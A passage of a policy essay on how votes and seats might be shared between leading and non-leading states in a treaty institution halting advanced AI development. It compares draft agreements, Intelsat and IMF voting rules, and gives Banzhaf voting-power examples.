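# Votes and voice for non-leading states in an institution that halts advanced AI development

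## What a halt institution would decide, and why non-leading states want a say

A halt agreement would be a treaty under which governments stop the development of AI systems more powerful than today's. Its advocates worry most about superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system reliably under control. The treaty would bind states, and each state would bind the companies and laboratories on its territory. AI already in use could stay in use, but the treaty would ban training more powerful systems, most likely by capping computing power. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can find and count these chips and buildings more easily than they can find a new algorithm.

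A halt institution would run such a treaty. It would revise the cap as training methods improve and small clusters of chips come to do what once took large ones, order inspections of suspicious data centres, and at some point judge whether it had become safe to resume development. Its members would fall into two very unequal groups. The leading states, at present the United States and China, have the frontier developers and computing power. The non-leading states are all the others, more than 190 of them. How the two groups should share votes and seats is an open question, because no halt agreement exists and no government has proposed one, although private groups have written drafts.

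### How far governments have gone

The closest thing to an official proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed it in September 2026. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. This is well short of a halt, and the signatories left open what the convened states could decide and how they would vote. The list had grown to 21 countries by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but neither leading state.

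On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed it that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open for endorsement, so counts differ. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

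The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training. This falls short of a halt because no international body could order a shutdown, and the signatories set no common limit that would trigger one. Their only step toward a joint institution was "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration opens by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI.

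Who did not sign the Paris Call matters as much as its text. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The leading states have meanwhile discussed AI incidents and weapons with each other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described this as a modest step at a meeting without major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards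 that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A number of non-leading states, by contrast, are asking for an institution. A halt would need both groups, and neither has yet had to tell the other what share of the votes it would accept.

### Who leads, and what the others hold

Computing power is very unevenly spread. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their data set of 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%, which leaves a tenth for everyone else. The data set covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and ran to March 2025, a long time ago in this field, so the figures give only an order of magnitude. The two leaders are also unequal. Bessent, who is not a neutral source, said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should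 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and that the most advanced American chip it could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200.

A non-leading state can still have power, and even an AI industry. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both signed the Paris Call as developers. Non-leading states differ in what each could contribute to a halt or withhold from it.

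Supply-chain states control inputs to advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, Japanese firms supply other equipment and materials, and South Korean firms make much of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. These governments could stop deliveries to a state that broke the halt and help track where the machines and chips went. If they refused, a violator could keep buying. Taiwan, where most of the most advanced AI chips are made, is also a supplier, but it has no UN seat and Beijing claims it as its own territory, so its place in any halt institution would be disputed. Supply-chain states would probably not be a neutral group between the two leaders. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks, according to EconoTimes'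 *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

Some states, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, host data centres for foreign developers, who can rent chips there if they have none at home. The American government evidently thinks this matters, since AsiaOne reported that its new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A host state could admit inspectors, hand over records of who rented what, and cut the electricity. If it refused to admit inspectors, they would have no lawful way in.

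The remaining states, which are most of the world's, have few chips and make no part of them. Their leverage comes from their territory, where a developer might move to escape the halt, and from their participation in any penalty. This leverage would probably grow with time. If better algorithms keep lowering the computing power that a dangerous system requires, more countries will be able to host a breach, and a halt that needed perhaps ten cooperative governments in its first year might need a hundred later.

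All of these states also have a stake that does not depend on what they control. About four in five people live outside the United States and China. They would suffer from an AI catastrophe as much as anyone, and a halt would also deny them any medicines or growth that stronger AI might have brought.

### The five decisions

Almost everything a halt institution would vote on falls under one of five kinds of decision, and the consequences of a failed vote differ sharply between them.

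| Decision | What the members would vote on | What follows if they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inspection | Sending inspectors to a data centre, chip factory or laboratory, if need be against the will of the state it stands in | The suspicion stands, and any breach goes on |
| Tighten a limit | Lowering the cap on computing power, or extending it to a new way of training AI | The old cap stays, and better algorithms wear it away |
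| Loosen or end the halt | Raising the cap, or letting development resume | The halt continues |
| Penalise a violator | Suspending a member's votes, or cutting off its supply of chips | The violator keeps what it gained |
| Change the rules or budget | Amending the treaty, or paying for inspectors | The old rules stay, and the money may run out |

A blocking minority is the smallest group of states, or share of votes, that can stop a decision. In the third row, such a minority keeps the halt in place, but in the other four it can weaken the halt without any state openly voting to do so. A state under suspicion has a motive to gather a blocking minority against an inspection or a penalty. Non-leading states have reason to fear both that the leaders will resume development on a date that suits themselves and that the halt will last for decades while the leaders keep the strongest existing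 systems. One voting rule is unlikely to serve all five decisions equally well.

### Decision costs and exploitation costs

Any such rule involves a standard trade-off in the law and economics of international organisations. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) distinguishes decision costs, the time and bargaining needed to get enough members to agree, from exploitation costs, the harm a decision does to members who voted against it but must live with it. Raising the required majority increases decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because a majority can override fewer states.

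In a body of 100 equal members, a simple majority rule allows 51 members to act and up to 49 to be outvoted. A three-quarters rule raises the number needed to act to 75 and limits the number who can be outvoted to 25. Under consensus, the body adopts a decision only if no member objects, so no member can be outvoted, but any one of them can block a decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, concludes that states readily join a body with a unanimity rule but then find it slow, whereas majority rule is quick but deters states that expect to be in the minority. Weighted votes, which give some members more votes than others, attract powerful states but increase the risk that weak ones will be exploited.

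Both decision costs and the risk of exploitation would be unusually high in a halt institution. A few weeks' delay over an inspection could let a developer finish a training run or move its chips. Either side could also exploit the other. A majority of non-leading states might vote to make the leaders share their technology, or the leaders, if they held most of the votes, might exempt their own military laboratories. Posner and Sykes expect groups of similar states to settle for lower majorities, since members who want similar things have less to fear from one another, but few groups would be as varied as the members of a halt institution. Nearly everything in the table above concerns money, security or amendments, which Forethought notes are usually subject to the strictest voting rules.

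States have found intermediate arrangements, such as the voting rules of Intelsat, the international satellite communications body that the United States could have replaced with a system of its own. Forethought reports that under Intelsat's interim rules, an important decision needed the American votes plus a further 12.5%, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European votes. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision and bargain over it, but not block it permanently.

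A more common protection for weak states is the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans proposed that such states join organisations that powerful members are likely to dominate because a free right of exit insures them against later exploitation. In their regression analysis of organisations that states created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. A halt can hardly offer easy exit, because one departing state with enough chips could undo it, so every other member would want leaving to be slow and difficult. If leaving is hard, the distribution of votes has to give weak states much of the protection that an exit clause gives them elsewhere.

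Leading states can also argue for more votes on practical grounds. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) argues that large states need more voting power because they may otherwise take less part in an organisation or work behind the scenes to undo its decisions. This is a strong argument in the case of a halt, which would fail if the United States or China ignored it. But the article also gives a second reason: a typical decision affects more people in a populous country. That would justify more votes for India, Indonesia and Nigeria as much as for the leading states.

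Posner and Sykes consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They blame great powers less than the difficulty of designing a rule that permits efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

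### Legitimacy in two senses

If the two leading states ran the halt by themselves, critics could call it a technology cartel, because the states that already have the most powerful AI would forbid all others to catch up, enforce the ban themselves, and decide when AI development can resume. The most direct answer to that charge is to give other states votes that can change the outcome.

Whether the answer succeeds depends on what one means by legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes two senses. Normative legitimacy is a right to rule, meaning to make rules and penalize those who break them. Sociological legitimacy is the widespread belief that an institution has that right. An institution can have one without the other. A halt institution might deserve obedience but not get it because most governments took it for a cartel. Or it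 might win broad trust by distributing seats generously while two members made every real decision elsewhere.

Buchanan and Keohane tie legitimacy to content-independent reasons. A state has such a reason when it complies with a rule because of where the rule comes from, whether or not it likes the rule. This is crucial for a halt, because a government that admits inspectors only when it agrees with the inspection has not accepted the institution's authority. Buchanan and Keohane also argue that support based on moral reasons may be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, since interests change and threats lose credibility. The temptation to break a halt could well grow as the technology became easier to develop, so self-interest alone seems a poor basis for compliance.

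Buchanan and Keohane deny that an institution gains the right to rule just because every member state joined freely. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights, and it is hard to see how the consent of such a government could confer a right to rule on anybody. States may also consent under pressure. Buchanan and Keohane observe that states must belong to the World Trade Organization to take an effective part in the world economy. A small state that would lose its supply of chips by staying outside a halt would be in much the same position.

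They do not require an institution to be fully just or fully democratic before anyone owes it support. States disagree about what justice requires, so if support depended on their agreement, no institution would have any. A non-leading state could therefore reasonably accept fewer votes than China and still regard the institution as legitimate, though it is harder to see why it should accept votes that never affect the outcome.

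### Votes and voting power

A state's voting weight is its share of all votes. Its voting power is how often its vote decides the result, and the two can differ greatly. The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. A member has a swing in every possible coalition that has enough votes to win but would lose if that member left. The member's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all members.

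Suppose A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and 51 are needed to win. No state can win alone. A and B together have 98 votes, and C has 51 with either of them, so any pair wins, and both its members are necessary. All three together have 100 votes, but no single state is necessary, because any two are enough. Each state is therefore necessary in two winning coalitions, which gives it two of the six swings and a third of the power, so C is as powerful as A despite having 2% of the votes to A's 49%.

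The result depends on the threshold. Three states can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and the next table shows how many of them can act under different rules.

| Votes needed | Coalitions that win | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | 4 of 8 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 67 (two-thirds) | 2 of 8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 100 (all must agree) | 1 of 8 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

With a two-thirds threshold, C keeps its two votes but loses all its power, because A and B need each other to win and never need C. When all must agree, C again has as much power as A and B, but only one of the eight possible coalitions can win a vote, which is a small example of the problem of decision costs. Small changes in weight can matter just as much. If two votes move from B to A under a simple majority, so that the states hold 51, 47 and 2, A can win every vote alone.

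The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in practice they are not. If A and B are the United States and China, C decides every question when they never vote on the same side and none when they always vote together, yet C's index is one third in both cases.

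## What existing draft agreements offer non-leading states

Private researchers have done most of the work on how a halt institution might make decisions, and they disagree about who should decide. One draft begins with a council of two states, though its earlier version had a council of fifteen. Another plan would have non-leading states start without either leading state.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning every training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a run) and monitoring runs above 10²². Some developers had already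 passed the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that limit.

### A council of two

Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to sites that a party finds suspicious). Every "proactive" decision needs consensus. A technical body under the Director-General tracks chips and proposes changes to the limits, and either council member can veto its decisions. The council may invite other parties to its deliberations, where they can see sensitive information and join the debate but not vote.

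Any party may request an inspection, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, but only the council can approve it. The United States could on its own refuse a Brazilian request to inspect a data centre in Texas, while Brazil would have no vote if the United States and China wanted to inspect a data centre in Brazil. Article III does not require a council member to recuse itself when it is under suspicion, so a leading state could also veto a finding against itself and thereby block any penalty the council might recommend.

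The draft partly remedies this. Each leading state would use its own intelligence services for verification, so neither would depend on a council vote to learn what the other was doing. Few non-leading states have satellites and intercepts of that quality. Article XII is more useful to some of them because it lets any party act on credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. Permitted actions range from trade restrictions to, as a last resort, a narrow military strike, and the council reviews any use of cyber or military force. The Netherlands could therefore stop deliveries of lithography machines without winning a vote, but most states have few exports they could use this way.

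The Director-General can lower the cap immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A leading state that disliked the new cap could decline to approve it, and Article III does not say whether the Director-General may issue the same change again.

Raising the cap, ending the halt, or adopting amendments requires the agreement of both leading states and nobody else. A leading state that wanted to resume development alone would have to withdraw, which takes 12 months' notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But nothing would stop the two leading states from resuming together whenever they both wanted to.

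### Who approves a training run

Article IV contains the draft's least equal clause. Any training run between the two limits, in any member state, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. The developer would hand over its code and open its data to supervised review, and the technical body would share information about the run with the United States and China.

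These runs can be quite small. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and reach the lower limit in about a week. A university in Nairobi or a company such as Mistral would therefore need permission from two foreign governments for fairly ordinary work, while Kenyan and French inspectors would have no say over a run in California. Foreign inspectors would also learn a good deal about their hosts' methods. Non-leading states with an AI industry might object to these controls more than to the lack of a council vote, since the controls would affect their developers every month.

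In return, most states would pay little under the draft and receive some benefits. Only Council members fund the regular budget. Parties keep access to AI chips for permitted uses, and every signatory sends staff to the division that decides which research to restrict. States that stay out lose the right to own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and may face sanctions. Given that choice, almost any government might sign, but Buchanan and Keohane thought that consent given under this kind of pressure could not confer a right to rule.

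### Do two members decide faster than fifteen?

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that only the United States and China are indispensable to an agreement, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but the draft leaves the choice of states to negotiation. Six months later, MIRI was less encouraging about expansion, describing the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two leading states.

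The practical argument for a smaller council is weaker than it looks, because a council's ability to act depends on its voting threshold as well as its size. Two members can form four coalitions, counting the empty one, and under consensus only one of them can approve a proposal. Fifteen members with one vote each can form 32,768 coalitions, and under simple majority exactly half of them can approve a proposal. If every coalition were equally likely, the larger council would approve twice as many proposals. Coalitions are not equally likely, and fifteen delegations take longer to consult. But the smaller council consists of the two states with the most reason to suspect each other, and they would have to agree on inspections even when they did suspect each other.

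Requiring consensus also makes it hard for the council to expand as promised. Every new member would gain a veto, and in a council of five, only one of the 32 possible coalitions, the one with all five members, could pass a decision. The two founders would have to agree on each admission, and each would have reason to reject states friendly to the other. Admitting South Korea or the Netherlands under the same voting rule would also slow the council down, which Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid.

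Both leaders would probably have a veto in practice, whatever the treaty said. If a majority ordered an inspection in Texas and Washington refused, no inspector could force a way in. A majority vote would still give the other members a common and lawful ground for responding, for instance by cutting off chip supplies together. When the accused state can veto the finding, each of the others has to respond on its own judgement and take the blame alone.

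In the draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". On that estimate, the leaders need other states' cooperation, which gives those states considerable bargaining power. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain holdouts without worldwide adoption. If so, states without chips have less bargaining power, but supply-chain states have more, because the United States and China do not control all those inputs by themselves.

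MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) further defends the two-state start by comparing the halt to a defensive military alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta suspended their feud to fight Persia, and the Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany. The comparison helps explain why two hostile governments might cooperate, but it is less useful for choosing voting rules. Several of these alliances lasted only a few years, whereas the halt might last for decades. MIRI observes that coalitions survive only as long as the threat that created them, and concedes that superintelligence may not look like a clear or external threat. If the danger appeared remote after ten quiet years, member states would need some other reason to keep obeying, and a state that had never had a vote would have fewer such reasons than most.

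### The earlier draft with fifteen seats

MIRI's draft replaced a far more inclusive one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence. The earlier draft has much the same technical limits but a different governing structure. All parties would meet in a conference, with one vote each, to adopt the budget and elect most of the council. The council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats that rotate among regions. No member would have a veto.

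| | Website draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 5 designated and 10 elected members | United States and China, with room to expand |
| Votes needed for an inspection | Simple majority | Consensus |
| Smallest group that can block one if all vote | 8 of 15 members | Either member |
| Monitored training runs | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it extends the review | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
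| Who learns about a declared run | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
| Parties outside the council | One vote each in the conference | Debate by invitation, without a vote |

In the fifteen-seat council, the ten elected members could order an inspection of an American site even if all five permanent members voted against it. They could also appoint a Director-General on their own, since that takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes. The quorum is also ten, so the five permanent members could not block a meeting by walking out, but six elected members could. When the council has to approve a change to the technical rules, it first seeks consensus, and if it has not reached one within 24 hours, a majority decides.

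Neither leading state seems likely to accept this. The distribution of seats is also odd for an AI treaty. Russia, France and the United Kingdom would hold permanent seats because of a 1945 settlement, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to win election every two years. The draft's commentary cites the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, but that board reserves seats for the most technically advanced members, which would produce a different list of states.

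The commentary to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft considers starting with two states instead. It acknowledges that governments might not trust a central agency with so much authority, and that a bilateral arrangement would require each leading state to give up less autonomy and be less transparent. The draft takes the inclusive form to illustrate what could happen if many governments came to see a common danger. The choice between the two designs therefore depends on a forecast of which governments will become frightened first, and how many. Taiwan gets no vote in either case, but both drafts suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does under the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

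### A coalition without the leaders

A plan from late 2025 reverses the order of entry by having middle powers sign a binding agreement first and then press the United States and China to join. Middle powers are states with significant international influence but no prospect of winning a race to superintelligence. The drafters reason that these states have only bad options if they wait. They can ally with one superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins, or hope that nobody loses control of the technology.

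The agreement would take effect once its signatories held at least 20% of world economic output and at least 20% of world population. Neither leading state would have to sign. The two conditions resemble a double majority, but they apply only to the treaty's entry into force, not to later votes. Rich countries alone would fail the population test. The European Union has over a sixth of world output but only about 5 or 6% of the world's people, while India has nearly 18% of the people and under 4% of the output. Together they would probably pass both tests, the economic one narrowly, so the plan gives populous countries a strong bargaining position at the start, when the signatories settle the terms.

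Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to states outside the agreement and imports of AI services from them. Each red line an outside state crossed would trigger a heavier penalty, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

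The plan's published summary sets entry conditions and escalating penalties but has no voting rule. For verification, it cites Articles IV to IX of MIRI's proposal, which leaves out Article III and its council. Automatic penalties could replace some votes, because members would have agreed in advance how to respond to each breach. But somebody must still decide whether a breach has happened, and intelligence about a secret training run is usually open to dispute. A member that feared the cost of an embargo could always say that the evidence was too weak. The red lines would also need revision as algorithms improved. Both tasks require rules on who votes and how many members can block a decision.

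One early critic of the plan objected that the United States could press members separately, with offers or threats that rewarded early defection. Recent events support the objection. Brookings, an American think tank, cites a June 2026 export-control directive that required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. American rules also reach some chip-making equipment produced abroad, so even the Dutch and Japanese governments do not fully control the supply of that equipment, which is their strongest source of leverage.

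The drafters conceded that they had not had time to address this problem in their first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but relied more on members' conviction, arguing that a government that expects superintelligence to end in extinction, or in permanent rule by one superpower, would be difficult to buy off. The critic also doubted that economic pressure would work on a superpower that thought it was two to five years from a decisive advantage. The drafters replied that they had included the right of self-defence for this reason, and that sanctions might slow a programme even if they failed to stop it.

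Heavy penalties for leaving would make the lack of a voting rule more serious. A small state would have to accept those penalties before it knew whether a few large economies could outvote it. If the plan succeeded, the two leaders would eventually apply to join a body whose rules they had not written. They would presumably ask for extra votes or a veto as a condition of joining, and the founding members would have to decide how much weight to give to having joined first.

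### Votes in proportion to investment

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the Oxford research group Forethought, is the only one of these plans with exact voting shares. It does not propose a halt. It describes a joint project, led by the United States, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence. The plan is relevant here because members would stop frontier training outside the project, which for everyone else would look much like a halt run by somebody else. Its appended treaty text would forbid members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. Countries that stayed outside would have to respect the same limit or lose all AI-related trade.

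The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, the share of the project they own. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

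On ordinary questions, the United States holds 52% of the votes and therefore wins every vote. The other members together hold 48% but have no voting power, because they cannot change the outcome even if they all vote the same way.

If governments have bought all the equity for sale, so that every share carries a vote, the United States can block any major decision. Even with US support, a decision needs at least five of the other eight founders, because the threshold is two thirds of the nine. Any four founders acting together can therefore block a major decision, however few shares they own. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought includes for their place in the chip supply chain, could do this.

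States outside the founding group do much worse. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and the nine founders together hold 67%. Even if the other states bought every available share, they would hold only 33%, including the reserved equity, so they could not block a major decision unless at least one founder joined them.

Governments are unlikely to buy all the shares. Shares held by companies carry no vote, and unsold shares presumably carry none either, so any shares governments do not buy raise the American percentage of the votes. That percentage also depends on whether countries that are in good standing but have not joined can vote with the 10% of equity reserved for them. Forethought includes this equity in its distribution of votes, but the treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

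| Equity for sale that governments buy | US share of votes if the reserved 10% can vote | US share if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 points | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Half (11.5 points) | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| None | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the bottom row, the United States alone would have two thirds of the votes. Only the separate requirement of six founders would then restrain it, and the treaty text leaves that requirement out. This small drafting omission would remove almost all the protection that the plan gives non-leading states. Under that text, if governments bought no more than one point of the equity for sale, the United States could amend the treaty, enforce it and decide which countries were in good standing without any allies. If the reserved equity could not vote, governments would have to buy more than 11 points to prevent this.

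Most countries wouldn't get board seats either, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and 1% of that is $10 billion. A country of 50 million people would receive about 0.06% of the equity from the reserved portion. The plan does offer such countries a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have no votes to enforce that promise. Forethought admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to place any international check on the United States.

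### What Intelsat's members could block

The model for this arrangement is Intelsat, the satellite body whose falling majority requirement came up earlier. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders allocated votes by expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on later members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

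Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the vote in addition to the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so even with their support the United States needed at least four points from Europe. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5%, but only for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. A united Europe could block the others permanently. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, which suggests that the rules mattered mainly because they influenced negotiations, since each side knew what would happen if talks failed.

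The United States had agreed to renegotiate later in return for quick and favourable terms. The final agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Forethought's plan for the AGI project includes a similar promise. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

The timing of a renegotiation may matter more than the promise of one. Intelsat's smaller members could still withhold things the Americans wanted, such as consent to ground stations on their territory. Five years after AGI, a government that controlled it might need very little from anyone, leaving the other founders with little to bargain with. Under a halt, non-leading states would probably gain leverage, so they could more safely accept a poor share at first in exchange for a fixed date to revise it. *Harnessing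 AI*, an older proposal for a global AI treaty, similarly gives superpowers and early members temporary voting advantages.

The allies are also in a stronger position than Europe was in the 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they could not. For AGI, Forethought suggests that supply-chain states could threaten to withhold lithography machines or other equipment, and advises the allies to form a bloc before opening talks with Washington. In negotiations over a halt, supply-chain states would likewise probably get better terms by bargaining together before the United States and China agreed on a text than by asking for a council seat afterwards.

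### Regulators, monitoring costs and keys

Other proposals leave the distribution of votes open or move the important decisions elsewhere. A Narrow Path, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the most dangerous AI development for 20 years and then build international institutions to keep the ban stable. Its executive summary does not allocate votes. During the ban, national regulators sufficiently independent of politicians would do much of the enforcement. One critic doubts that China's one-party system would allow such a regulator. If a national regulator were not independent, a vote in an international council would be worth little unless foreign inspectors could check the regulator's work.

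*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving the power to pause development to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. Technical staff might well decide faster than diplomats. But many states have no such institute and would need another way to take part in the decision.

Two papers from 2026 still centre on the leading states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a pause could last under Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project needs less and less time to overtake the frontier. The model supports cooperation until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved, which is well short of Plan A's 60 months, and cooperation fails from the start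 if the cost is doubled. Countries that make chips or host data centres hold records that could make monitoring cheaper, so the leaders have a selfish reason to include them. These countries would be more likely to share their records with an institution in which they had a vote.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a wider group of China and the members of NATO, which would include the Netherlands but leave out Japan and South Korea. The paper expects the signatories to press other states to sign because AI could endanger all of humanity. That danger would also support giving those states a vote.

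The paper also describes an enforcement method that would hardly need votes. Signatories would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Forethought's plan has a version of this, with kill switches in the project's data centres that the leaders of all nine founding states could use. A key gives a small state a veto that does not depend on its share of the votes or on a larger state's willingness to obey. This veto would be most useful if the leading states decided to resume development early, because the machines would stay off by default. It would not work on chips that a government had never declared, and finding those would still require enough votes to approve an inspection.

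## The International Monetary Fund: votes in proportion to economic weight

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, has used weighted votes for about 80 years. The richest members supply most of the money and have most of the votes. Almost every state belongs (191 in total), so poorer states have evidently found unequal votes tolerable. The Fund's history also shows what can happen when the weights go out of date.

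### How a member's votes are computed

Every member has a quota, which is the most money the Fund can oblige it to provide. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and determines most of its votes. The Fund states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, each worth about $1.34.

Each IMF member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502% of the total, plus one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, according to the IMF. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of these, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The United States also has 1,452 basic votes, but its quota, which the IMF lists as SDR 82,994 million, adds about 830,000 votes.

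The next table adds China and the Marshall Islands, one of the smallest members. The figure for China's share of the votes comes from *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025).

| Member | Share of quotas | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.42% | 16.49% |
| China | 6.40% | 6.08% |
| Ethiopia | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Marshall Islands | 0.001% | 0.03% |

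Basic votes make up a third of Ethiopia's total and nearly all of the Marshall Islands', but less than 0.2% of the United States' total. They increase a tiny state's voting weight many times over, but its share of all votes is still close to zero.

A formula that members agreed in 2008 guides the size of quotas. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, set it out as follows:

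calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is a blend, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the volume of a country's payments to and from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows swing from year to year, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent, which the Fund calls a compression factor, slightly narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country scores 1,000 times as high as another inside the brackets, its calculated share is about 700 times as large.

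Every part of the formula is open to dispute. Colodenco and her co-authors argue that market exchange rates undervalue developing economies and that the openness measure double counts cross-border flows, which favours advanced economies. Governments also negotiate quotas rather than letting the formula determine them. They usually apply the formula only to newly created quotas, so a member's old share can outlast the economic position that once justified it.

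### What it takes to block a decision

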